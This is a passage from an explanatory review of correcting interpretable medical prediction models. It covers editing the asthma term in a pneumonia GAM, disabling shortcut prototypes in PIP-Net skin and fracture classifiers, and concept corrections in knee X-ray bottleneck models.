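$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{(i,j)\in S} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability of death, $x_j$ is the patient's value for feature $j$, and $\beta_0$ is a baseline that all patients share. The curve $f_j$ shows how much feature $j$ adds to or subtracts from the log-odds. It can bend or jump, unlike the straight lines of logistic regression. $S$ is a short list of feature pairs, and each $f_{ij}$ is a grid of values that a reader can view as a coloured map. The pneumonia model had 46 single-feature terms and 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs.

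Anyone with the 56 graphs and a calculator could reproduce a prediction, so the graphs are faithful to the model, whereas a heat map may not be. Editing one curve changes the predicted log-odds by exactly the amount drawn for patients in the edited range, and does not change them for anyone else.

The graphs also exposed problems that the earlier project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because these patients received earlier or more aggressive care too. The heart-rate curve had a strange shape because the database recorded both normal and missing values as zero, so no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120.

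Caruana and colleagues compared the models by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. They also tested the models on a larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
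| GAM with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The GAM with pairs performed about as well as the two tree methods, which combine hundreds of trees and are too complex for anyone to read. The table does not include a neural network, but Caruana and colleagues say the old network scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on these pneumonia data, which would place it close to the GAM with pairs.

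### One patient before and after the edit

Caruana and colleagues propose repairing the asthma term either by setting it to zero or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. The example below applies both repairs to a 45-year-old woman with asthma. The baseline and the age score match the published model. The other values are invented, because the asthma term appears only as a graph.

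| Term | Original | Asthma set to zero | Asthma redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Age 45 | −0.27 | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| All other terms | −1.33 | −1.33 | −1.33 |
| Asthma | −0.40 | 0 | +0.40 |
| Total (log-odds) | −4.20 | −3.80 | −3.40 |
| Predicted risk of death | 1.5% | 2.2% | 3.2% |

The last row comes from $p = 1/(1+e^{-\text{total}})$. A hospital that treated patients at home when their predicted risk was below 2% would send her home under the original model and keep her in hospital under either edited model.

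Setting the term to zero also slightly affects patients without asthma. The training procedure shifts each curve so that its average over all training patients is zero. If one patient in ten has asthma and scores −0.40, the other nine must each score about +0.04. For a woman who differs from the patient only in not having asthma, the edit therefore lowers the predicted risk from 2.3% to 2.2%. Because each curve averages zero, an editor can remove a term without changing the average log-odds.

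A model retrained without the asthma column could recover part of the asthma pattern from other features in the data, such as wheezing, chronic lung disease and the patient's number of diseases. Deleting the asthma term from the finished model leaves the curves for those features unchanged, but they may already contain some of the pattern. A patient with both asthma and chronic lung disease would still get the reduction in predicted risk for lung disease unless the editor removed that too.

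### GAM Changer

In 2015 such edits required someone who could write code. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, a team that included Caruana, built a tool called GAM Changer that runs in a web browser and lets people edit the curves with a mouse. The user selects part of a curve and chooses an operation:

- Move raises or lowers the selected part.
- Interpolate replaces it with a straight line between its ends.
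- Monotone makes it only rise or only fall, with the smallest change that achieves this.
- Align sets it to the value at its left or right edge, or to its average.
- Delete sets it to zero.

The tool has several safeguards for these operations. It recalculates accuracy after every edit, for all patients, for those in the selected range, or for a subgroup such as women. It lists the features that distinguish the affected patients from the rest. It also keeps a history of edits, where users can record their reasons and return to an earlier version. Users must review every edit before saving the model.

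Wang and colleagues used GAM Changer to edit the pneumonia model with a physician from their team. They set the asthma term to zero, which they called conservative because one could argue that asthma should raise the risk. The age curve dropped after 100, as if those patients were 30 years younger, and they raised that part to the level of slightly younger patients. This lowered overall accuracy by only 0.0004, but among the 28 affected patients in the sample, the edited model wrongly predicted death for two more survivors. The tool also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women.

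Another model predicted which of 26,564 children at a large hospital should receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The predicted risk dipped at temperatures of 103–104°F, perhaps because doctors wait to see whether medicine brings a fever down before they treat for sepsis. The physician flattened the dip so that the model would not underestimate these children's risk. Moderately fast breathing is common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis who don't need sepsis treatment, so the physician kept a flat stretch of the breathing-rate curve instead of drawing a straight line through it, as a purely statistical smoother might have done.

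Most of these edits raised the predicted risk, because the physician considered missed sepsis worse than a false alarm. Wang and colleagues note that they would edit a prostate cancer screening model differently, because false alarms do more harm there. The team planned to adapt the sepsis model for use in a large hospital and study its performance over time.

They also watched seven data scientists edit a model of loan repayment. All seven gave the tool the top rating for enjoyment, but they had volunteered through the website of a GAM software library and already used such models at work. Their disagreements are more informative. In one part of the model, applicants with almost no debt scored worse than those with a little. Five participants found this plausible, since people without debt may have little experience of repaying it. Two of the five raised the score anyway, one of them because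 a model should not "punish people with no debt". Another would not change it without asking a finance expert. One participant worried that anyone could add any relationship they wanted, and another thought retraining the model would be more objective. Physicians editing a risk model could disagree in the same way, and the tool can record their reasons but can't determine who is right.

### What the edited figure means

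The asthma pattern differs from the ruler in a skin photograph because it correctly describes what happened to these patients. The difficulty comes from the decision that the model was supposed to support. Two risks are involved for a patient with findings $x$:

$$r_{\text{hospital}}(x)=P(\text{death}\mid x,\ \text{admitted})$$

$$r_{\text{home}}(x)=P(\text{death if treated at home}\mid x)$$

The data contain only admitted patients, so the original model estimates $r_{\text{hospital}}$, but a doctor deciding whether to send someone home needs $r_{\text{home}}$. Ambrosino and colleagues acknowledged this gap in 1995. They assumed that patients with a very low risk in hospital would not have a higher risk at home, which is false for asthma, and planned to test the assumption on data that included outpatients.

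In the worked example, the edit raised the woman's predicted risk from 1.5% to 2.2%, which is roughly the hospital risk of a similar patient without asthma. Her risk at home might be 3% or 15%, but nobody has measured it. The edited model therefore gives asthmatic patients a figure that is neither their risk in hospital nor their risk at home, while still giving everyone else their hospital risk.

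The original test data can't show whether the edit was right. Suppose the original model is well calibrated and 1,000 admitted patients resemble this woman. About 15 of them would die, as the original model predicts, but the model with the term set to zero predicts 22 deaths and the redrawn one predicts 32. Both edits make the predictions worse for these patients, and would do so even if they brought the model closer to the risk such patients would face at home. GAM Changer's accuracy display has the same limitation, because in the pneumonia session it used 5,000 patients from the training data, all of whom had been in hospital.

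Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, criticise the edit on these grounds. They credit the readable model with exposing the problem, but argue that Caruana and colleagues (2015) should then have said that the model was built to answer the wrong question, rather than patching the asthma weight and any others that looked counterintuitive. Later writers who cited only the 2015 paper blamed machine learning for missing the context.

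Patching also corrects only the treatment effects that look odd. The asthma term attracted attention only because treatment had pushed the risk below average. Suppose intensive care cuts another group's risk from five times the average to twice the average. Their curve would still show a raised risk, as a physician expects, so nobody would edit it, yet the model would badly understate the danger of sending them home.

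A surprising curve can also have causes other than treatment. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model of deaths from covid-19 in which current smokers appeared to have a lower risk. This was probably because the model also included respiratory diseases, which smoking causes, and these accounted for part of its harm. Policy-makers initially took the result to mean that smoking protects, and France almost excluded smokers from its shielding policies. Someone who edited the smoking term as if treatment explained it, as it may for asthma, would be correcting the wrong fault. Even the asthma explanation is less certain than most retellings suggest, since Wang and colleagues say only that researchers suspect it.

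There is still a reasonable case for editing. Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to vary patients' care just to collect unbiased data, so developers have to work with the data they have. An editor who knows that the model understates a danger can at least move the figure in the right direction. This leads to some unnecessary admissions, which can do harm because, as Caruana and colleagues note, low-risk patients are safer when treated at home. These arguments justify keeping asthmatic patients out of the "send home" group, but not showing a doctor "2.2%" as a probability of death. A hospital could get the same protection more honestly by having the software give no score for asthmatic patients and refer them to a doctor.

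### Modelling the treatment instead

Data on patients who were treated at home provide better evidence. Fine and colleagues (1997) used such data in *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia*. Relias Media's *Pneumonia* reports that they derived their rule from over 14,000 inpatients, then checked it in other groups, including one with outpatients. Of the 1,575 patients in that group whom the rule placed in its three lowest risk classes, seven died. This test gives far better support for sending patients home than one on inpatients alone. However, doctors had still chosen whom to send home, and probably admitted the asthmatic patients who worried them.

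Van Geloven and colleagues recommend "predictions under interventions", which estimate a patient's risk under each treatment the doctor is considering. For pneumonia, the developer would name the options, home and hospital, and collect data on patients who received each. The data would also have to include everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome, such as how ill the patient looked, a condition that *From algorithms to action* (2022) calls "unconfoundedness". If it holds, established methods of causal inference can estimate both risks. None of these methods can recover $r_{\text{home}}$ from the Pittsburgh data alone, because none of those patients stayed at home.

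A quicker method, adding treatment to the model as an input and switching it from "yes" to "no", can give misleading estimates of risk without treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues illustrate this with a model built on data from more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, it predicts an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years, but 8% if the medication input is switched to "no". She should not stop taking the medication, because the higher prediction probably reflects the past high blood pressure that led doctors to prescribe it. An "intensive care" input in the pneumonia model could mislead in the same way, since the asthmatic patients who did not go to intensive care were probably less ill.

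Validation is easiest in a randomised trial, where chance decides the treatment and the usual accuracy checks are valid for each option. But these trials tend to be small and selective. Van Geloven and colleagues also want trials that randomise whole hospitals to use a model or not, to find out whether patients do better when it is used. *From algorithms to action* adds that such a trial can't directly confirm the predicted risks, because doctors in each hospital still choose who gets which treatment.

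### Readable models or explained black boxes

The asthma case is often cited in a wider dispute over whether high-stakes decisions should rely on black boxes, models whose calculations are secret or too complicated for a person to follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining such models is likely to perpetuate bad practice, and that developers should build models people can read instead. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) questions whether a high-stakes decision ever needs a black box, and says that most developers don't try to build a readable alternative. In a 2017 talk, Caruana imagined a model trained on a million patients with an AUC of 0.95, and said it would not be safe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it.

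This position is strongest on correction. Setting a term to zero in an additive model removes that term completely, whereas penalties on a neural network's explanations often leave some of the shortcut in place and may change the heat map more than the model.

The usual reply is that patients also benefit from accuracy. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, 2005) calls for models with the highest possible predictive performance. In the pneumonia evidence, accuracy and interpretability hardly conflict. None of the eight methods compared in 1997 was clearly best, and in 2015 the GAM with pairwise interactions beat both tree methods on pneumonia and came within 0.001 of the better one on readmission. But these comparisons are old and used tables of named measurements, so they provide little evidence about newer methods and none about images. A curve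 for each pixel of an X-ray would be useless to a radiologist, so interpretable image models have to learn for themselves which image parts to use.

Another objection is that a readable model can be too large for anyone to read. The readmission model used 3,956 features, so Caruana and colleagues didn't try to examine all of it. For each of three patients, they showed the six terms that added most to the patient's risk. A bad term that ranked low for all three would have gone unnoticed, much as it would in a short list of a black box's main reasons. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* also argues that explanations of black boxes still help doctors spot wrong outputs.

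Readable models also carry a risk because people may read their curves as causal effects. Van Geloven and colleagues think this mistake is less likely with a black box's inner workings, though its explanations can lead to it too. Caruana and colleagues warn that their curves show correlations, and that adding or removing a feature and retraining would change the curves for the other features. A physician who says "asthma doesn't lower the risk of death" is right about patients at home but wrong about the patients in the data, so an editor has to know which group the model is for before changing the curve.

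## Switching off unwanted image features in skin and fracture classifiers

An editor could delete the asthma term from the pneumonia model, but a network that classifies photographs has no separate term for a patch beside the lesion. A developer has to train the network to ignore the patch or build it so that the patch has its own term. Researchers have tried both approaches on the public skin-lesion images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) mentioned earlier.

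About half of the benign lesions in that collection have a coloured patch next to them, and none of the malignant ones do. This shortcut lowers the cancer score, unlike the ruler in the opening example, which raised it. A patient whose melanoma was photographed beside a patch could therefore be told that the lesion is harmless.

### Penalising the patch's contribution

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, proposed the first remedy, contextual decomposition explanation penalisation. This is CDEP, one of the six methods that Friedrich and colleagues later compared. Contextual decomposition takes a group of pixels $S$ and splits the network's output scores into two parts, working forward through the layers:

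$$g(x)=\beta(x_S)+\gamma(x)$$

Here $\beta$ is what the group contributed and $\gamma$ is everything else. If $S_i$ is the set of patch pixels in image $i$, training minimises the usual prediction loss plus

$$\lambda\sum_i\lVert\beta(x_{i,S_i})\rVert_1$$

The penalty is zero when the patches contribute nothing. (The full method also rescales $\beta$ and allows targets other than zero.)

The gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues depends on how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. When a network has clearly detected a patch, a small change in the patch may barely affect the output, even though the patch still adds a lot to the score. CDEP penalises the whole patch's contribution, $\beta$, including interactions between its pixels. It also needs less computation, because penalising a gradient means differentiating it again, whereas $\beta$ comes from a forward pass, so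 a developer can freeze the early layers and retrain only the last few.

A program marked all the patches by dividing each image into regions and flagging those whose colour differed strongly from typical Caucasian skin. The rule suited this collection, but on darker skin it could flag the skin itself.

Rieger and colleagues used 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant images, and averaged the results over three training runs:

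| Training | AUC, images without patches | F1, images without patches | AUC, all images | F1, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary, patch images left out | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

CDEP scored best on every measure, but only by a small margin. Leaving out the training images with patches worked almost as well, but discarded about half the benign images. The gradient penalty's poor scores are weak evidence against it, because Rieger and colleagues had to train it in small batches and could not try many settings due to memory limits. In Friedrich and colleagues' comparison, CDEP did not improve accuracy on patch-free images.

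Neither test set contains a malignant lesion with a patch, the case where the shortcut does harm. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, created such cases by pasting patches into malignant images. According to *Special Issue on "Advances in Skin Lesion Image Analysis"*, they largely removed the shortcut by adding patches to all the images, so that a patch no longer distinguished the classes.

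### How PIP-Net scores an image

Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) introduced PIP-Net, an image classifier, for photographs of birds, cars and pets. It learns its own prototypes, which are similar to the terms of an additive model.

The network divides the image into a grid, 13 by 13 cells in the medical version. For each cell, it outputs the probability that the cell shows each of 768 prototypes, and these probabilities add up to one. The first stage of training uses no labels. The software makes two altered versions of every image and trains the network to assign matching cells to the same prototype. The network could do this trivially by assigning every cell to one prototype, so a second loss term requires each prototype to appear somewhere in every batch of images.

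The second stage uses only the label of the whole image, such as "benign", and nobody has to mark where the disease is. For each prototype $d$, the software takes the highest probability anywhere in the image as its presence score $p_d$, between 0 and 1. The score for class $k$ is

$$o_k=\sum_d p_d\,w_{dk},\qquad w_{dk}\ge 0$$

Training pushes most of the weights $w_{dk}$ to zero, which is why the layer is called sparse. A person can read the remaining weights as a scoring sheet, on which a prototype can add evidence for a class but never subtract it. If the image contains no relevant prototype, every score is zero and the model abstains.

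A person can disable a prototype by setting its weights to zero for every class, without masks or retraining. The prototypes' contributions add up to the class score as exactly as the curves do in the pneumonia model. But the curves have names such as "age", whereas the reader has to work out what a prototype stands for from sample image patches.

### Four medical datasets and their faults

Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, trained the model on the ISIC images, on a public set of bone X-rays called MURA, and on hip and ankle X-rays from a Dutch hospital group. Their results on the test images were:

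| Dataset | Test images | Accuracy | Abnormal images recognised | Normal images recognised | Prototypes in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions (ISIC) | 3,097 | 94.1% | 67.0% | 97.7% | 119 |
| Bones (MURA) | 3,197 | 82.1% | 72.0% | 91.3% | 75 |
| Hip fractures | 1,864 | 94.0% | 94.9% | 93.2% | 99 |
| Ankle fractures | 5,202 | 77.3% | 76.9% | 77.8% | 29 |

The skin result is less impressive than it looks, because always answering "benign" would be correct for 88% of the test images. PIP-Net also missed a third of the cancers.

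A trauma surgeon helped compare the fracture prototypes with medical knowledge. The ankle prototype that appeared most often marked Weber B fractures of the fibula, the most common type, although the training labels recorded only whether there was a fracture. Most of the important prototypes were in places that made medical sense. A few with low weights marked soft tissue at the top of the foot, and no one could explain why.

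Inspecting the prototypes also revealed faults in the data. One hip prototype responded to text in the upper right corner of a few X-rays. An ankle prototype that counted towards "fracture" showed casts and splints, which meant that the dataset included follow-up X-rays it was supposed to exclude. In MURA, rotated text counted towards "normal", and a prototype for metal hardware led the researchers to an X-ray that contained metal but was labelled "normal". Some of these prototypes had no weight in the final model but still appeared because the first stage of training learns whatever recurs in the images, useful or not. A hospital can delete the faulty images before it trains the model it will use. This may be the method's most practical benefit, since it doesn't depend on a later repair working.

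### Disabling the patch prototypes

For the skin model, Nauta and colleagues used patch masks made by Rieger and colleagues to identify the prototypes that stood for patches. They counted a prototype as patch-related if at least 20% of the places where it appeared overlapped a mask. Forty-three prototypes qualified. No clinician took part in the selection, though Nauta and colleagues point out that a person could have looked through the 119 prototypes instead. Disabling the patch-related prototypes left 75 in use.

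| Test images | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.1% | 93.5% |
| Malignant, as photographed | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| Malignant, with a pasted patch | 9.1% | 65.7% |
| Benign, with a patch | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Benign, without a patch | 95.6% | 93.8% |

Before the patch prototypes were disabled, pasting a patch beside a cancer usually made the model classify the cancer as benign. One such image scored 271.7 for benign and 48.1 for malignant. Disabling the prototypes reduced the benign score to 0.2 and left the malignant score at 48.1, so the model correctly classified the image as malignant.

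This is much stronger evidence than the CDEP table because the test includes the dangerous case. The correction did little harm on the ordinary test images, where the edited model caught about eight more cancers but raised about 27 more false alarms. Overall accuracy fell slightly, and a developer who looked only at that figure would have rejected the correction. However, the patches were easy to correct for because they are brightly coloured, the researchers knew about them in advance, and the benign lesions provided plenty of other evidence. On benign images with patches, the average number of relevant prototypes fell from 13.6 to 2.6, but the remaining prototypes were nearly always enough to classify the image correctly.

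In the hip model, Nauta and colleagues found the shortcut by looking through the prototypes, without using a mask. Of the 42 prototypes that counted towards "fracture", 20 responded only to one X-ray view, which emergency room staff take when a patient can't be moved. Most patients who can't move after a fall have broken something, so the view predicts a fracture whatever the bone looks like. When the researchers disabled these prototypes, about half of the images with that view scored zero for both classes, so the model had apparently been classifying those images by the view alone.

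Abstaining is less misleading than predicting "fracture" from the edge of a hospital bed. But the patients affected are among the most likely to have a fracture, and the edited model gives no prediction for them. The software would also have to display a zero as "no answer", since a doctor could easily take it to mean "no fracture". Nauta and colleagues give no accuracy figure for the edited hip model. Disabling a prototype doesn't teach the model to use a valid feature instead, so a model that never learned to find the fracture in this view would need retraining.

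### Rejections that feed retraining

Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, built such a retraining loop, ProtoPDebug, for an older kind of prototype model called ProtoPNet. The software shows a person each prototype together with the training images that activate it most. The person can reject it, endorse it or pass over it. If she rejects it, the software cuts out the offending part of the image and stores it in a set of forbidden examples, for one class or for all. Endorsed parts go into a second set. The network then trains further with two extra loss terms. The one for forgetting is

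$$\ell_{\text{for}}=\frac{1}{v}\sum_{y}\;\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}^y,\,f\in\mathcal{F}_y}\text{act}(p,f)$$

where $v$ is the number of classes, $\mathcal{P}^y$ holds the prototypes of class $y$, $\mathcal{F}_y$ holds its forbidden examples, and $\text{act}(p,f)$ is high when prototype $p$ resembles example $f$. The term falls only when the closest match between the two sets becomes weaker, so it also discourages the network from learning the same shortcut again. The other term rewards prototypes for staying close to the endorsed parts. The rounds continue until the person finds nothing more to reject.

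A single rejection applies to every image that contains the feature, while a mask applies to only one image. In a test on photographs of five bird species, with coloured squares added to the photographs of three, the model needed three corrections to perform as well as one trained on clean photographs. A rival method that penalises prototypes for marking the wrong pixels did not reach that level even with masks for every training image.

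Bontempelli and colleagues also tried ProtoPDebug on chest X-rays. The training set held 250 images showing COVID-19 and 7,390 showing no disease. The test images came from two other collections, so this was an external validation. The F1 score rose from 0.26 to 0.54 during debugging, which is a large gain but still a poor result. If the score refers to the COVID-19 class, calling all 1,744 test images positive would give 0.51.

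Parise and Mac Namee (2024), in *Explainable Interactive Machine Learning Medical Image Analysis*, plan a system in which specialists accept or reject prototypes and edit rules such as "if prototype A and prototype B but not prototype C, then class B". They have not yet tested these corrections. So far they have tested ways to choose which images to label first, with a program supplying the labels. On small chest X-rays, a large network reached 87.8% accuracy when the software picked images for which the network's two leading classes were nearly tied, compared with 79.8% when it picked images at random. On three-dimensional fracture scans, the same strategy did worse than random picking.

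The plan would drop a prototype from the rules shown to specialists if they reject it as unclear, but keep it in the model because it may still help accuracy. This would improve the explanation without changing the model, which is worrying because the specialists could no longer see a shortcut if the rejected prototype carried one.

Hospital users have tried a version of the rejection step in an interface built by the Dutch hospital group that supplied the hip X-rays. The poster *Developing Interactive Systems for Enhanced Communication and Feedback Between Medical Experts* (Geerdink, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes how doctors use it to accept or reject PIP-Net's explanations and draw corrections. Most users were satisfied with the interface and liked being able to look up similar images. But it also offered YOLO, a widely used object detector, and every user thought YOLO classified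 and explained better than PIP-Net. Users also differed in how they drew, and some marks were too large and imprecise to train on. The poster doesn't give the number of participants or the accuracy after feedback, so it shows that doctors can use such a tool but not that their corrections improve the model.

A doctor's correction can also be wrong. *GRAPE* (Khanbayov, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) adds a check for this to a related prototype model. When a doctor draws a box and names a finding, the software compares how strongly each finding's prototypes respond inside the box, and warns her if a different finding's response is clearly the strongest. The check caught 85% of simulated mistakes at a favourable setting, but far fewer once the researchers limited false alarms to a level that a clinic might accept. Because it judges the doctor against the model's own output, it would also warn her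 when she correctly labels a region that the model misclassifies, which is when her correction matters most.

### What a prototype stands for

Disabling a prototype is safe only if it represents a single feature. The malignant skin test images contain no patches unless they are added artificially, so disabling prototypes that responded only to patches should not have changed how the original images were classified. Yet the share classified correctly rose from 67.0% to 69.3%, and on benign images without patches it fell from 95.6% to 93.8%. Some of the disabled prototypes must also have responded to ordinary skin, at least weakly, which is unsurprising because an overlap of 20% was enough for a prototype to be disabled. In the ankle data, the prototype for casts and splints also responded to soft tissue in a few images. Training the model for longer leaves fewer prototypes to inspect but makes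 each more likely to combine several features.

The network may also match patches for reasons other than the likeness a reader sees. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that specially crafted noise or JPEG compression artefacts could distort ProtoPNet's similarity scores. PIP-Net's first training stage is meant to prevent this, and it helped on bird photographs. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues checked how often a prototype's ten best matches showed the same part of the bird. PIP-Net averaged 92% with its best underlying network and 63% with the same type of network as ProtoPNet, which averaged 44%. For the X-rays, the researchers judged by eye whether a prototype's matches were consistent.

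Even a consistent prototype can be hard to interpret. The one that counted most towards classifying an image as a hip fracture always marked the joint between the thigh bone and its socket, while the break was often slightly lower. Nauta and colleagues suggest that the prototype may pick up signs of arthritis and bone loss, which are associated with age and make fractures more likely. They leave open whether it is a shortcut, so a surgeon would have to guess whether to keep or reject it.

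Recent tests on chest X-rays are less encouraging still. Khanbayov and colleagues trained PIP-Net to recognise tuberculosis, and it reached an F1 score of 0.96, but its evidence peaked inside the marked lesion in only about 5% of cases. Their own model reached about 12%, and the grid was coarse, so some of the misses were probably close to the lesion. Even so, a doctor looking through PIP-Net's prototypes would mostly see areas outside the lesion. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) reports a more basic failure. PIP-Net, trained on a public collection with 14 labels per X-ray, gave meaningful predictions for only two of them, "no finding" and "support devices". It scored exactly zero on the other twelve, which suggests that training broke down, and a different set-up might have avoided this. By comparison, the skin and fracture models each had only two classes to separate.

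### Shortcuts that return

A network retrained to avoid one shortcut can learn another. Bontempelli and colleagues saw this with unaltered bird photographs. The model first learned tree branches for one species. After a person rejected them, it learned a chain that also tended to appear with that species, which the person also had to reject. The replacements stopped after two rounds of corrections, and the average F1 score rose from 0.56 to 0.62. A person can keep up with the replacements when there are five species with two prototypes each, but a hospital model with a hundred prototypes would require far more patience from the person correcting it.

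PIP-Net can't learn a replacement shortcut unless someone retrains it after the edit, but the remaining prototypes may still encode some of the original one. The edited skin model recognised 69.3% of cancers in the original photographs and 65.7% when a patch was pasted in, so a patch could still make it miss a few. Nauta and colleagues suggest retraining the last layer after an edit to recover accuracy. If the training images still had patches only beside benign lesions, retraining could give more weight to any patch-related prototypes that the 20% rule had missed.

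A newer method avoids retraining by preparing alternative models in advance. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) describes Proto-RSet, which computes a large family of models that draw on the same set of prototypes and fit the data almost equally well. When a user rejects a prototype, the software finds a model in the family that doesn't use it within seconds. In a user study, the models stayed accurate after users gave feedback. In a case study on skin lesions, reasonable feedback improved accuracy, and the software identified removals that would reduce accuracy whichever model in the family was used.

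That last feature needs care in a hospital. If the data used to measure accuracy contain a strong shortcut, removing it will lower the measured accuracy, and the software will flag the removal as harmful. The edited hip model could no longer classify half of the emergency-room images, so by this standard the view would have been worth keeping.

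## Correcting a model through named clinical concepts

In a concept bottleneck model, the developers choose a short list of named concepts before training, whereas prototypes get names only afterward, if at all. The model estimates these concepts and predicts the diagnosis from the estimates alone. A radiologist who disagrees with an estimate can enter her own value, and the model recalculates the diagnosis.

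Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older design for modern neural networks and tested it on knee X-rays.

### Two functions and three ways to train them

The model consists of two functions:

$$\hat c=g(x),\qquad \hat y=f(\hat c)$$

The first, $g$, turns an image $x$ into a list of concept estimates $\hat c$. The second, $f$, turns those estimates into a prediction $\hat y$ and never sees the image. Training requires images that experts have labelled with both the concept values $c$ and the diagnosis $y$. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to use them:

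- Independent training fits $g$ to the experts' concept values and separately fits $f$ to predict the diagnosis from those same expert values.
- Sequential training fits $g$ in the same way, then fits $f$ to the estimates that $g$ produces.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising

$$\sum_i\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),y_i\big)+\lambda\sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i),c_{ij}\big)\Big]$$

Here $L_Y$ is the loss for a wrong diagnosis in case $i$, $L_{C_j}$ is the loss for a wrong estimate of concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the concept losses relative to the diagnosis loss. If $\lambda$ is close to zero, the result is an ordinary network with a narrow layer whose values may not correspond to the concepts they are named after.

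### The knee X-ray experiment

The data came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative and included 36,369 observations of knees from 4,172 patients. The models had to predict the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, which radiologists use to rate the severity of osteoarthritis from 0 to 4. Koh and colleagues merged the two lowest grades, which left a scale from 0 to 3. They used ten concepts: bone spurs and sclerosis (hardened bone) on the thigh bone and shin bone, and narrowing of the joint space, each scored separately for the inner and outer side of the knee. They dropped eight others, such as cysts, because almost no X-rays showed them.

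| Model | Error in grade | Error in concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 |

The errors are root mean squares, in grades in the first column and standard deviations in the second. The ordinary network has no concept layer, so its concept error comes from linear models fitted afterwards to its internal features. Making the prediction from ten concepts did not reduce accuracy on knees. Predicting from concepts did reduce accuracy on photographs of 200 bird species, where the independent model had an error rate of 24%, against 17.5% for the ordinary one.

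Koh and colleagues then simulated a radiologist who corrects the concepts. Their software replaced the model's estimates with the recorded values, starting with the concepts whose correction had helped most on separate validation data. Replacing two estimates cut the error in grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Without corrections, the independent model was slightly worse than the others, but it was the best once all ten values had been replaced, because its $f$ had learned from expert values.

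No radiologist took part, and a real one would not always enter the recorded value. *ClinNet* (2026), a paper on grading knee osteoarthritis, describes the Kellgren-Lawrence scale as inherently subjective, with notable disagreement between readers in early disease. The recorded values may also inflate the result. For every concept except joint-space narrowing, the Initiative's readers scored only participants who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit, and Koh and colleagues entered zero for everyone else. A "corrected" bone-spur value above zero therefore also gives $f$ the information that someone had already found arthritis in that participant.

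### One knee, corrected by hand

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose $f$ is a simple sum over three concepts, each scored from 0 to 3:

grade = 0.2 + 0.6 × narrowing + 0.4 × bone spurs + 0.3 × sclerosis

Radiologists have graded the knee 2. The model has largely missed the narrowing and somewhat overestimated the bone spurs.

| | Model's estimates | Narrowing corrected | Both corrected | Only spurs corrected |
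|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Bone spurs | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Sclerosis | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Predicted grade | 1.25 | 2.15 | 1.95 | 1.05 |

Correcting the model's value for narrowing moves the prediction from roughly grade 1 to roughly grade 2, and correcting its value for spurs too brings the prediction even closer to the correct grade. But if a radiologist noticed only the spur error and entered the true value, the prediction would get worse, because the two errors had partly cancelled out.

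Koh and colleagues used a small nonlinear network for $f$. When they replaced it with a linear $f$, like the one here, corrections helped less, and they could not explain why.

### From one patient to a lasting change

The radiologist's correction is still an override, because it changes the grade of one knee and leaves both functions unchanged. She has said which finding was wrong, but that changes the model only if someone stores her corrected value and retrains the model on it.

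Thapa, Quest and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, try to make concept corrections permanent, and they do so for classifiers that were built without concepts. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Take a trained image classifier, freeze it, and keep the features it computes just before its final layer.
2. Fit a linear map (with a constant shift) from those features into the space used by BioMedCLIP, a vision-language model trained on about 15 million medical images with accompanying text. In that space, an image should lie close to phrases that describe it.
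3. Choose a list of clinical concepts and compute a score for each from the mapped image.
4. Fit a linear classification head, which predicts the diagnosis from the concept scores.
5. For each held-out case that the head gets wrong, rank the concepts by how strongly a small change in each would affect the score of the correct diagnosis. Set the top concept to 0 or 1, then try every combination of the top two, and so on up to a limit, until the prediction becomes correct.
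6. Store the edited scores with the correct diagnosis as a new training example, and fine-tune only the head on these examples.

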